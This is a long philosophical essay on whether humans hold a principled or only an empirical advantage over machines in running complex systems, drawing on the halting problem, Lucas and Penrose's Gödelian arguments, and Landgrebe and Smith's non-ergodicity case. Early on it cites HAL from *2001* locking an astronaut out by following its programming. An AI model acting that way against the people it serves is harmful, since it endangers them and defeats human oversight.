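# Do humans have a principled advantage over machines in managing complex systems, or only an empirical one?

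## What would make an advantage principled rather than empirical?

Software makes a growing share of the decisions in power grids, financial markets, hospitals and supply chains, but many people hold that humans must stay in charge. They usually argue that a machine follows its rules, whereas a person can see that the rules are wrong. Mind Matters (2024), a commentary site on natural and artificial intelligence, uses the example of HAL, the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which locks an astronaut out. The site argues that HAL was "simply following his programming" and concludes that nobody should put AI in charge of everything without human oversight. Opponents answer that people could have seen that the rules were wrong before the financial crisis of 2008, but mostly did not. They think people are better than machines at some things for now, and that this may change.

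The two sides often misunderstand each other because "humans are better at this" can be a claim about the nature of machines or only about the machines people currently have.

### What a complex system is

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, gave a rough description of complex systems rather than a formal definition. Such a system has many parts that interact in a "nonsimple way", so that even somebody who knows every part and the laws governing how they interact cannot easily work out how the whole will behave. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) still uses his wording and gives the example that a power outage can take down the internet, and the loss of the internet can cause further power outages.

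A complicated system, like a complex one, has many parts, but its behaviour follows from them one by one. A large church organ may have thousands of pipes, but pressing a key sounds the pipes for that key, whatever the others are doing. A power grid can't be analysed part by part in this way, and an economy is even harder to analyse, because traders and firms change their behaviour once they learn what the central bank is doing. Feedback, delay and adaptation make the behaviour of a complex system hard to work out from its parts.

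Simon meant this as a practical difficulty. He thought one could believe that the parts explain everything in principle and still have to treat the system as a whole in practice. Such a difficulty depends on who is making the inference, and better instruments or a faster computer can reduce it. He also thought that many complex systems consist of subsystems connected loosely enough to study one at a time. Understanding Society's *Simon on complexity* (2013) questions whether this holds for systems in which small initial differences grow large over time.

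Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, use "complex" in a stronger sense. They too complain that people confuse it with "complicated", but they define a complex system as one that evolves, stays out of equilibrium and has no stable set of possible states. They hold that mathematics can model such a system only partially and for limited purposes. Simon's description alone gives neither humans nor machines a lasting advantage, but theirs might give humans one if it is right and if people escape the limit on mathematical modelling.

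Managing a complex system involves several tasks, which can be seen in the control room of a power grid. The operators observe the grid by reading line loads, frequency and the weather. They keep a model of it, such as a forecast of tomorrow's demand. They intervene by starting a generator or cutting off a factory. Sometimes they have to notice that the model has failed, for instance because thousands of households have put up solar panels that the forecast leaves out. Occasionally somebody has to change the goal, from the cheapest supply to keeping hospitals powered. Shen, Qu and colleagues (2026) write in *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* that management is hard because managers see only part of the system's state, feedback arrives late or distorted, and each intervention alters the conditions for later ones. Few people doubt that machines can observe, forecast and intervene. The everyday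 argument for human control is about noticing that the model has failed and changing the goal.

### Two kinds of lead

An advantage is empirical if some people have been measured doing a task better than some existing machines, and better machines could close the gap. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Machines Can't Do (Yet) in Real Work Settings* describes an example from a large shopping mall connected to Singapore's Changi Airport. People there had to filter and rank the security alerts because, in complex and changing settings, the software often could not tell important alerts from false ones. The "(Yet)" in the title marks the claim as empirical.

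A principled advantage is a lead that no machine, or no machine of a stated kind, could remove by improving, because it follows from what humans and machines are. Landgrebe and Smith make such a claim when they say that no machine will ever achieve artificial general intelligence, meaning intelligence that matches the general intelligence of human beings. They call their claim "modal and universal" and distinguish it from the "contingent and particular" failures of AI benchmarks. An audit showing that a coding test was faulty, or that its answers had leaked into the training data, weakens the evidence for machine ability but, as they say, does not prove that the ability is impossible.

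Someone has to keep measuring an empirical advantage, even if it is enormous and a good reason to keep people in the control room for years. A principled advantage would need no new measurements, though it could be too small to matter.

A human advantage is principled and useful in practice only if it rests on a limit on machines that meets three conditions. The limit must apply to every machine of the kind in question, including ones nobody has built (scope). Humans must not be subject to it (asymmetry). And it must affect how complex systems are managed (relevance). Even if a limit on machines is proven mathematically, the argument for human control fails if people have the same limit, or if nobody managing a system ever runs into it.

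### Chess and the halting problem

A principled advantage has to hold over any possible machine, and the human lead in chess held only over the machines of the time. For decades the best players beat every program. Their lead could seem principled because experts seem to know things they cannot state as rules, and a machine needs rules. American Scientist's *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* reports that engineers met this problem when they tried to write expert knowledge into software. But in 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match.

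Turing (1950) described the mistake in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He listed claims of the form "you will never be able to make one to do X", where X ranged from enjoying strawberries and cream to being the subject of its own thought. He noted that people seldom support these claims, and suspected that most rest on induction. People see thousands of machines, all ugly and each useful for one narrow purpose, and conclude that machines must be like that.

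Programs also turned out not to need the experts' method. The psychologist Thomas Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, discusses the similar case of Go, where the program AlphaGo beat one of the best players in history after many human lifetimes of simulated play. Go experts have found the play of such systems alien, because they could not tell what goal a given move served. Griffiths' explanation is that people break a problem into subgoals because their brains have limited computing power, and a system with enough of it can do without them. (Chess would have been a poor guide to power grids anyway. Both players see the whole board, and the rules stay put.)

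The halting problem is a much better candidate. Some programs finish and others run forever, and it can be very hard to tell which by reading them. For example, a short program could go through the even numbers above two and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that this program would never stop, and generations of mathematicians failed to settle it. The halting problem is to find a single program that can always tell correctly whether any given program will stop on any given input.

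Turing showed in 1936 that no such checker can exist. The usual modern proof starts by supposing that one does, called H. A second program, D, takes the text of a program and uses H to check whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. D then does the opposite, looping for ever if H outputs "stops" and stopping if H outputs "runs for ever". When D is given its own text, H's output about D is therefore wrong, which contradicts the assumption that H is a correct checker.

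This proof does not depend on the computer's speed or the programmer's skill, so it does very well on scope. As *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) puts it, "No amount of growth in performance will make undecidable problems decidable". The theorem concerns Turing machines, idealised computers with unlimited memory, but *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) points out that no known digital computer or standard quantum computer can compute anything a Turing machine cannot. The one loophole is an imaginary machine, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, that takes half as long over each step as over the one before. It would get through infinitely many steps in a finite time, and so could settle whether any ordinary program halts, but nobody knows how to build one.

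It is hard to show that a limit on machines does not also apply to humans. *In folly ripe. In reason rotten. Putting machine theology to rest* (2017) asserts that humans are not subject to the halting problem because a human being, like any form of life, would halt. But the problem is to determine whether a given program will halt, not whether the person or machine studying it will. Someone who gives up on the Goldbach program after a week still does not know whether it will halt, and a computer with a timer can give up too. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024), a work on AI and law, takes the safer position that the halting problem is unsolvable "with or without Artificial intelligence". Turing replied to those who wanted to use such results against machines that they had stated, "without any sort of proof", that the human intellect has no such limits.

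No program can determine, for every program, whether it stops. Whether people share this limit depends on whether human thought is computable. The philosopher Michael Rescorla (2024), in *The Computational Theory of Mind*, describes the view that the mind is a computational system. If that view is right, the theorem applies to a person as it does to any program. Someone could in principle write a program that does the opposite of whatever she predicts, and she would get it wrong or never answer. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence, Part 2*, reads the Church-Turing thesis as implying that human thought cannot solve any problem that a Turing machine cannot, though he grants that this is a conjecture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads the thesis more narrowly, as covering what a person can work out by rote with paper and pencil, which leaves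 open what a biological organ might do. So nobody has proved that people share the limit. But denying that the mind is a computer doesn't establish a human advantage, because a mind that isn't a Turing machine could still be unable to solve this problem.

The relevance of the halting problem is also doubtful. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) concludes from it that artificial agents cannot determine in advance whether they will find a solution or search forever. This is too strong, because the theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs but, as *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics* observes, not a method that works for some. The question does matter to anyone who checks software, since endless loops are a common bug. But a grid operator mostly needs to know whether one particular controller will respond within a second, and has a backup ready in case it does not.

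Landgrebe and Smith's argument at least offers something under each condition. Their limit is meant to bind every machine. It is relevant because they count all organisms and the whole of inanimate nature as complex systems. The asymmetry comes from their claim that the human brain can respond adequately to such systems without any preparation. The argument depends heavily on this claim, as they came close to admitting in an earlier exchange. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they granted that if the mind were just a machine, a computer could emulate it, and success would only be a matter of time.

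### Which machines, and which humans?

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "machine". Turing asked whether "there are imaginable computers which would do well" at his test, not whether the computers of 1950 would. He also wanted to include machines that their builders had made by a "largely experimental" method and could not explain. In this broadest sense, "machine" means any possible computer, and a claim about all possible computers needs a proof, or at least an argument that does not rely on examples.

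In a much narrower sense, a machine is a program with a fixed objective, such as a scheduler that picks the cheapest set of power stations for the next hour. Shen and colleagues describe most AI before the late 2010s in roughly this way, as models that developers trained for one problem and judged by a criterion set in advance. Such a scheduler cannot decide that minimizing cost is the wrong goal, because it represents no other goal. People have a principled advantage over machines of this kind in changing the goal, provided that people can change their own. But the advantage is minor, because an engineer can get round it by building a different kind of machine.

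Most of the current argument is about agents based on large language models (LLMs). Developers make an LLM by training a neural network on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, to reduce its errors. GPT-3, released in 2020, learned from over 400 billion word fragments, which Griffiths calculates is equivalent to more than 5,000 years of continuous speech. Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions, work through problems in writing before answering, and use tools such as a search engine or a calculator. To turn the model into an agent, they add ordinary software, called a harness, that gives it a task, carries out the commands it writes, returns the results, stores notes for later, and repeats the cycle until the task is done. The weights normally don't change during this process, so whatever the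 agent learns on the job is held in the text it is working from or in its stored notes.

An LLM-based agent therefore does not fit the picture of HAL very well. Training has given it general tendencies that it cannot simply drop, but it receives its current goal as text, which it can criticize like any other text. One has to measure whether the criticism is any good and whether the agent acts on it.

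So the claim that a machine cannot notice that its goal is wrong is true almost by definition for the cheapest-supply scheduler. It is unproven for computers in general, and has to be tested by experiment for LLM-based agents. People can easily mistake a failure by the scheduler, or by this year's agents, for proof that no machine could ever notice.

"Human intelligence" is ambiguous too, since it may mean the intelligence of one person or of an institution. Griffiths notes that a person has far less than a million hours of experience in a lifetime, has a single brain of fixed capacity, and cannot copy its contents into another brain. People get round these limits by forming institutions, in which they divide up the work, write things down and teach the next generation. Some institutions also have members whose job is to find fault with the others. The claim that humans notice when the rules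 are wrong could therefore mean that a lone operator would notice, or that it would take an auditor, a rival department and a newspaper.

The result can depend on whether we compare the machine with an individual or an institution. A monitoring program may well look good next to a single tired operator, but it looks weak next to an institution that can sack its managers and rewrite its own objectives. If the human side may count as an institution, though, the machine side may too. Developers can run many copies of an agent, have them check one another, and transfer what one system has learned directly to the next. Copies do tend to share faults, and Kolt and colleagues warn that failures in systems built on the same underlying model may be correlated, so a thousand copies may amount to far fewer than a thousand independent checkers. This weakness is empirical, because developers don't have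 to use the same model for every checker.

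## Does Gödel's theorem show that minds can see what machines cannot?

Turing proved that no computer can solve the halting problem, but his proof doesn't show that people can. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961) used a theorem published by the logician Kurt Gödel in 1931 to argue that for every machine there is a truth of arithmetic that a person can see but the machine cannot prove. Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, the text of a talk he gave in 1990, explained that he had not used Turing's result because it doesn't show that rational people can do what computers cannot. If his argument works, people have a principled advantage over every computer, at least in arithmetic.

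### What Gödel proved

A formal system consists of axioms, statements accepted without proof, and rules for deriving further statements from them. A computer must be able to check whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step follows the rules. Peano arithmetic is the standard example for whole numbers. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent system is useless because, in ordinary logic, every statement follows from a contradiction.

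Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that any consistent formal system with a modest amount of arithmetic has some arithmetical statement that it can neither prove nor disprove. The second theorem is that such a system cannot prove its own consistency.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* sketches the proof for a formal system F. Gödel gave every symbol, formula and proof a code number, much as a computer stores text as numbers. Whether a string of formulas is a proof of another formula then becomes a question about two numbers, which F can settle by calculation. He then constructed a sentence, G, that F proves equivalent to "no number is the code of a proof of G in F".

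Suppose F proves G. Then some number is the code of that proof, and F can confirm this by calculation, so F also proves that G has a proof. But that amounts to the negation of G, so F is inconsistent. If F is consistent, therefore, it does not prove G. No number is then the code of a proof of G, and since G amounts to exactly this claim, G is true. (To show that F can't disprove G either takes a slightly stronger assumption than consistency, or a modified sentence that J. Barkley Rosser found in 1936.)

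The second theorem comes from repeating this reasoning inside F. F can prove "if F is consistent, then G". If F could also prove that it is consistent, it would prove G, which it cannot do.

G is unprovable in F, but another system can prove it, if only by taking it as an axiom. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every number sequence of a certain kind eventually reaches zero, and in 1982 two other mathematicians showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove this. Goodstein had used methods stronger than those of Peano arithmetic, and a programmer can give a computer those methods too.

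### Lucas's argument

Lucas reasoned as follows:

1. Any machine is a concrete version of a formal system. It has a finite number of kinds of operation and of built-in assumptions, so with enough paper somebody could write out everything it does as a series of derivations. The statements it can put forward as true are the theorems of that system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, it cannot put forward its own Gödel sentence as true.
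3. A human who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
4. So the human is not that machine.

The natural response is to add the missing sentence to the machine's axioms. Lucas replied that this makes a new machine with its own Gödel sentence. The same is true if the machine has what he called a "Gödelizing operator", which keeps adding such sentences forever. The operator has a finite description, so the enlarged system has another Gödel sentence outside the infinite series. He compared the debate to a game in which the mechanist, who believes that the mind is a machine, first names a definite machine, and Lucas then finds a Gödel sentence that it cannot prove.

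He wanted to show only that minds and machines are not the same, so one difference was enough for him. He granted that machines are superior to minds in some respects, and that the question they cannot answer is "niggling" and even trivial. He also allowed that a very complicated machine might one day start doing things on its own account and answer the Gödel question correctly. In that case, he wrote, its builders would have created a mind, and it would no longer count as a machine.

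That last concession makes the first premise true by definition, but it also makes the argument much less useful to anyone who wants people to stay in charge. Engineers might still build something that runs a power grid as well as any person could, even if Lucas would not call it a machine.

### Penrose's version

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* sets out the later version, following a summary by the philosopher David Chalmers. Suppose that a formal system F captures all my mathematical reasoning. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that whatever I prove is true, so F is sound. F′, which adds to F the assumption that I am F, is also sound, so I know that its Gödel sentence is true. F′ cannot prove that sentence, yet if I am F, F′ contains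 all the reasoning I have just used. This is a contradiction, so no formal system captures all my mathematical reasoning.

This version is supposed to derive a contradiction from the mere assumption that I am some machine, so nobody has to produce a particular machine and vouch for it. But the reasoning also assumes that I know I am sound, and one can escape the contradiction by giving up that assumption instead.

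Penrose argued that if mathematical understanding is not computation, something in the brain must do what no computer can, and he looked for it in quantum processes in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells. The Encyclopedia reports the objection that the brain is too warm and its proteins too floppy for such effects to make much difference to neurons. Even if Penrose is right about the physics, his limit applies only to computers, and an engineer who understood the process in the microtubules might be able to build another kind of device that uses it.

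### Can we tell that the system is consistent?

Gödel's theorem shows that G is true *if* F is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected in 1960 that people can see no more than this. F can prove the same conditional. To assert G itself, a person must also know that F is consistent. Lucas's argument therefore requires people to be able to tell whether any given system is consistent, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "highly implausible".

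The early history of the theorem supports Putnam. In July 1932 Alonzo Church suggested in a letter to Gödel that the theorem would not apply to Church's own system of logic. Rosser and Stephen Kleene later proved that system inconsistent. Even Church, a leading logician and one of the founders of the theory of computation, had not seen the inconsistency in a system he designed himself.

Lucas answered that the mechanist has to supply the missing premise, since anyone who offers a machine as a model of the mind ought to be able to vouch for its consistency. If he can't, one can ask him whether the machine would assert its Gödel sentence. If it would, it is inconsistent and can't be a model of the mind. If it would not, there is something it can't prove, so it is consistent, and a human can conclude that the sentence is true.

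The deduction is valid, but the human got the decisive fact from somebody else. A machine could draw the same conclusion if it were given that fact as a new axiom. Lucas would say that the new axiom makes it a different machine, but the human has also gained a new premise. The argument therefore compares an informed person with an uninformed machine. The mechanist also cannot always answer, because determining whether a machine will ever assert a given sentence is in general as hard as the halting problem.

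In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised a separate difficulty, that each of us might be a Turing machine without being able to find out which one. Writing down a machine's Gödel sentence requires the machine's exact specification. If the human mind runs on a formal system, that system may be too complicated for anyone to grasp, and then nobody could write down the sentence that is supposed to set us apart from machines.

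Lucas replied that other mathematicians, and computers, could help work out the Gödel sentence, and that a mechanist who won't specify the machine has not really claimed anything. The first reply fails if mathematicians together can't understand the specification, or if they can read it but can't tell whether it is consistent. The second sets too high a standard, since people can have good reason to think that a watch is clockwork without having seen the inside. Benacerraf doesn't have to show that we are such a machine, because the possibility is enough to undermine a proof that we are not.

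### Machines that make mistakes

Putnam suggested to Lucas in conversation that human beings might be inconsistent machines. People do contradict themselves, and an inconsistent machine can prove every sentence, including its own Gödel sentence. Lucas replied that our contradictions are mistakes, which we drop when we notice them, whereas a truly inconsistent system would assert anything at all.

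This overlooks the possibility that a mind contains a contradiction that is never discovered. Lucas conceded in 1990 that against this possibility "the Gödelian argument can avail us nothing". He argued instead that a mechanist who believes all minds are inconsistent has given up on reason and so can't argue for mechanism either. But every large piece of software contains bugs, and engineers still have good grounds for trusting most of its results. A person may likewise hold a contradiction on one subject and argue well about others. Also, in "paraconsistent" logics, a contradiction does not make everything provable.

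Penrose tried to separate mathematicians' ordinary slips from what they regard as "unassailably" true. He thought only the second category has to be sound, because mathematicians can correct their slips by their own standards. The computer scientist Drew McDermott replied with an example recounted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and competent mathematicians could not tell this slip from an established truth until the error was found in 1890.

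Assuming that we know ourselves to be sound may lead to paradox even if our minds are not machines. Take a sentence that is true exactly if I do not know it. If I knew it, it would be true, and so I would not know it. Therefore I don't know it, which makes it true. But I have just proved it, so it seems that I do know it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that a formal version of this paradox relies on essentially the same assumption as the Gödelian argument, namely that I can come to know such a sentence by going through its proof. The paradox does not require me to be a machine, so it is a reason to distrust the assumption rather than the view that minds are machines.

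Well before Lucas wrote, Turing told the London Mathematical Society in a February 1947 lecture that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent" (excerpted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*). Gödel's theorem limits machines that never contradict themselves, but a machine can still guess that its Gödel sentence is true if it may also guess wrongly about other things.

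The logician Hartley Rogers suggested a machine that provisionally adopts unproved statements, such as Goldbach's conjecture, and drops any that lead to a contradiction. Lucas replied that such a machine would not escape his argument, because it still follows rules and one can therefore construct a Gödel sentence for it as for any other machine.

A simple program shows what is wrong with this answer. The program takes every statement of the form "no number has property P", where a computer can check P for any particular number. It labels each statement true as soon as it receives it, then tests 0, 1, 2 and so on, and removes the label if it finds a counterexample. A standard Gödel sentence has this form, since it amounts to the claim that no number encodes a certain proof. At any moment some of the labels may be wrong, but the program will eventually remove every wrong label and will never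 remove a correct one. The Gödel sentence of every consistent system is true, so it will keep its label.

The program does not violate Gödel's theorem, because the theorem covers systems whose theorems a computer can list, and no computer can list the statements that this program will never withdraw. As a result, nobody can tell in general which of its current assertions are final. Mathematicians who relied on Kempe's proof in 1885 could not tell which of their assertions were final either.

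Agents based on large language models are even further from Lucas's machine. He allowed it to choose at random, but only between steps that could not lead to inconsistency. A language model normally picks its words partly at random, without that restriction. It sometimes gets arithmetic wrong and contradicts itself, so its assertions are not the theorems of a consistent system, and the second premise does not apply to it.

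### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel was more careful than Lucas or Penrose. In a 1951 lecture he concluded that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or there are "absolutely unsolvable" mathematical problems. The problems he had in mind concern diophantine equations, which are polynomial equations whose solutions must be whole numbers.

Suppose some machine could produce exactly the mathematics that an idealised human mind, with unlimited time and no errors, could ever prove. The machine's Gödel sentence would then be true, but the mind could never prove it. So either no such machine exists, or some mathematical problems are permanently beyond us.

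This disjunction is generally accepted. The philosopher Peter Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, argues that one can prove it once the concepts are sharp and the background assumptions explicit, and that Lucas's and Penrose's arguments for the first alternative fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a "wide consensus" that they fail. Gödel believed the first alternative, but he knew that it did not follow from his theorems. He believed it because he thought that human reason would be irrational if it asked questions it could never answer, but nobody has shown that reason can answer every question it asks.

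Recent AI results in mathematics do not settle which alternative is true. AI systems now produce proofs. Some are written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, but mathematicians still have to check the rest for errors. The correct proofs are evidence against the idea that only people can find new proofs. However, a Lean proof is a derivation in a formal system, and Lucas never denied that machines could produce those.

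### Would it matter for a power grid?

Suppose Lucas was right that people escape a limit that applies to all computers. The remaining question would be whether that limit affects the management of complex systems. The limit is that each machine can't assert one particular sentence about whole numbers, constructed specially for that machine. Operators don't need to assert that sentence to start a generator, nor do central banks need it to set an interest rate.

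Gödel's theorem does not apply to some of the mathematics that engineers use. Alfred Tarski showed that the elementary theory of the real numbers, with addition and multiplication, is complete, and that a mechanical method can settle every question in it. Engineers can write the steady-state equations of an alternating-current grid in polynomial form, so the method can in principle determine whether a given model of the grid has a state that keeps every voltage and line within its limits. The general method is far too slow for a large grid, but the obstacle is computing time, and people doing the calculations by hand would be much slower.

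Lucas's defense of the argument also makes it less relevant to managing complex systems. The philosopher David Boyer objected in 1983 that everything a person actually does in a lifetime is finite, so a machine could reproduce it. Lucas replied that the issue is one of "potentiality rather than actuality", meaning what a living mind could still go on to do. That may be a fair reply in a debate about the nature of mind, but what a grid operator could prove with unlimited time doesn't help her keep the grid running tonight.

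Turing wrote in 1950, in a passage that Lucas quotes, that a human who catches out one machine has not triumphed "simultaneously over all machines". Lucas thought this irrelevant, since he was asking whether any single machine could equal a mind. But Turing's point matters to managers, who can use more than one machine. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of Peano arithmetic using a principle that Peano arithmetic cannot prove. A second program can check a first in the same way, using assumptions that the first lacks. Gödel's second theorem gives a reason to have a checker outside the system, but the checker need not be human.

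Lucas did think the theorem had wider implications. He wrote that a conscious mind can reflect on its own performance and criticise it without needing an extra part, whereas a machine that takes its own performance into account becomes a different machine. This is close to the claim that only humans notice that the rules are wrong. But a grid company's software can discover that the demand forecast leaves out thousands of solar panels by comparing the forecast with the meter readings. Whether this makes it a different machine doesn't matter to the company, and the comparison doesn't require the software to prove its own consistency.

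## Are complex systems beyond what a machine can model?

Lucas's argument was about sentences that grid operators don't need. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith make an argument about weather, markets, conversations and brains, so it would matter a great deal to managers if it were correct.

Landgrebe and Smith (2019) made an early version of the argument in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*. They claimed that general intelligence requires dialogue, that a program needs a mathematical model of human dialogue to take part in it, and that nobody can produce such a model. Their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, extended the argument to all complex systems. The second edition (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) kept the core argument, and they defended it again in their October 2026 paper.

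### The argument

In outline, they reason as follows:

1. A computer executes algorithms, and an algorithm implements a mathematical model. Without an adequate model of a system, no amount of computing will reproduce the system's behaviour.
2. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its surroundings.
3. Complex systems are non-ergodic, and mathematics can model them only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
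4. So no computer will ever match human intelligence.
5. The human brain nevertheless responds adequately to complex systems, without any preparation.

The fifth claim plays no part in deriving the fourth, but without it people would have no advantage.

In *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) explains that a model is adequate, in the book's sense, if its predictions are accurate enough for the task at hand. He also lists the seven features the book ascribes to a complex system. The system's parts change over time, as do its boundaries with its surroundings. The parts differ in how they interact, and several physical forces act at once. A supply of energy keeps the system away from equilibrium, small differences at the start can grow large, and the system is non-ergodic. The 2026 paper calls non-ergodicity the formal core of the argument.

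### Ergodicity and Peters's gamble

A process is ergodic if watching one case for long enough gives the same averages as looking at all possible cases. If a casino rolls a fair die all year, the average roll will be close to 3.5, and so will the average of a million dice rolled once each. If a factory makes half its coins with heads on both sides and half with tails on both sides, tossing them is not ergodic, because half of the factory's coins will come up heads, but somebody who picks one coin and keeps tossing it will see only heads or only tails.

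Let X(t) be the quantity at time t and E[X] its average over all possible histories. The process is ergodic if (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt approaches E[X] as T grows, for almost every history. Equivalently, the system does not divide into separate regions that its histories never leave, unlike the coins, which divide into two kinds.

Landgrebe and Smith take their main example from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so the average wealth over all players grows by 5% a round. But a player who plays for a long time will win about as often as she loses, and one win and one loss together multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so she loses about 5% a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949).

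If many players start with $100 each, after two rounds a quarter of them have $225, half have $90 and a quarter have $36. The average is $110.25, but three quarters of the players have lost money. After 100 rounds, the average is about $13,150 and the median is about 52 cents. Only about one player in seven is still ahead, and a few of them are so rich that they pull up the average.

Anyone who manages an economy or a pension fund should know this, because a policy that is good on average can ruin nearly everybody. But a non-ergodic process can still be easy for a machine to model. A few lines of code can simulate the gamble, and calculating the typical player's loss takes only a square root.

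Landgrebe and Smith accept that the example is too simple to generalise to real complex systems, which they think lack its recurrent patterns. Non-ergodicity therefore adds little to their argument, which now depends on how many such patterns real complex systems have. They have many, such as the rise in electricity demand every morning and the extra stock that firms order before Christmas. Other events never repeat, and one has to examine each system to find out how much a manager can rely on its patterns.

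### From the gamble to machine learning

Developers train a model by reducing its average error on a set of examples, and they hope its error in use will be close to that average. Statistical learning theory guarantees, roughly, that the two will be close if there are enough examples for the kind of model. The guarantee assumes that the training examples and the later cases come from the same fixed distribution.

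Landgrebe and Smith argue that in a non-ergodic process, later cases come from a different distribution than the training cases, so excellent results in training and testing "[provide] no guarantee as to future performance". For example, a program that learned to forecast electricity demand before households installed solar panels has no guarantee of forecasting it accurately afterward. Landgrebe and Smith believe the same will always be true of anything involving human intelligence.

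They are right that the guarantee fails under distribution shift, but non-ergodicity is not the same as distribution shift. If someone draws a two-headed coin from the factory and trains a program on its first thousand tosses, the program will correctly predict every later toss of that coin. The process is non-ergodic, but the distribution of that coin's tosses hasn't shifted. Conversely, a program trained only on January's weather faces a shift in July, even though the seasons recur regularly.

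A machine can still perform well after losing a guarantee that it will. People drive in unfamiliar cities without a theorem proving that their habits will carry over, and they usually reach their destinations.

Some guarantees don't assume a fixed distribution. Suppose a grid company has ten forecasting programs and scores each hourly forecast from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst possible). It gives each program a weight, lowers the weights of programs that do badly, and each hour uses the forecast of one program chosen at random in proportion to the weights. Computer scientists showed in the 1990s that the expected average error of this method stays close to that of whichever program turns out best, whatever the sequence of events. With ten programs and 10,000 forecasts, the gap is at most about 0.01. But the guarantee is only relative to the ten programs, so if none of them accounts for solar panels,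 the company's forecasts won't either.

### Two objections from theory

Some defenders of AGI appeal to a theorem about neural networks. In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs to any desired accuracy, if the layer is large enough. They argue that if intelligent behaviour is a function from situations to responses, some network should be able to represent it.

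Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorem proves that such a network exists, but not that training will find it. The theorem also assumes a fixed function and a bounded range of inputs, whereas a complex system keeps producing new kinds of situation. These are good reasons not to treat the theorem as proof that AGI is possible, but they don't show that AGI is impossible.

The other objection comes from physics. In 1985 David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system, and showed that perfectly simulating quantum systems would require a quantum computer. His proposal is now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. The brain is a physical system, so if the principle is true, a computer could in theory do whatever a brain does.

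Landgrebe and Smith can't answer that the mind is something more than physical, since they are strict materialists. They give three other answers:

- The principle is a conjecture about physics, which nobody has proved.
- A simulation needs equations and a starting state. For a brain, that would mean the quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, plus the surroundings with which the brain exchanges energy and information. Nobody can measure this.
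- Even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system, so it would not predict an open environment.

The last answer conflicts with their claim about people. A brain is also a non-ergodic system with only one history, and they say it responds adequately to its environment. If so, an exact simulation of the brain, given the same inputs, would give the same responses. It would not need to predict the environment any better than the brain does.

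The point about measurement is more convincing, but it is a practical one. They write that simulation being possible in principle is compatible with the "in-practice unobtainability of relevant models". To show a principled advantage, they would also need a reason why nobody will ever obtain the models or build a machine that can manage complex systems without them.

### No method yet, or no method ever?

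In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the computer scientist William Rapaport (2023) separates two meanings of the claim that we cannot model complex systems. It may mean that we know of no method, or that there can't be one. He thinks Landgrebe and Smith assert the second, stronger claim but argue only for the first. Their book gives the halting problem as an example of the kind of impossibility they have in mind. Turing proved his result by assuming that a program could always tell whether another program halts and deriving a contradiction, but Landgrebe and Smith derive no contradiction from the assumption that a complex system can be modeled.

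Landgrebe and Smith argue that modelling complex systems would require extraordinary new mathematics. In the University at Buffalo release *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), Smith said that it would take a revolution greater than the invention of the calculus, and that "We are not holding our breath." According to Rapaport, the book relies on physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg for the view that such a revolution will never happen. He replies that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined the calculus either.

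There is evidence that brains are hard to model. *Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous reader's essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that biologists could not model the behaviour of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, even though it has only 302 neurons and they had mapped all the connections between them. This is a good reason to doubt anyone who promises a simulated human brain soon, but it doesn't show what biologists will be able to do in a century.

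In a review of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, the AI researcher Walid Saba (2022) calls the book perhaps the strongest argument ever made against human-level AI. He is convinced that no known mathematics describes the mind, and he gives a good example of how training data can become outdated. If self-driving cars fill the roads, their combined behaviour may change how everyone drives, and data from before their arrival would then no longer describe the traffic they face.

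But Saba also points out that "never" is a very long time, and that people can build systems they cannot model. For example, a programmer can write a program that rewrites itself as it runs. Such programs run on ordinary computers, even though no general method can predict what they will do, because that method would have to solve the halting problem.

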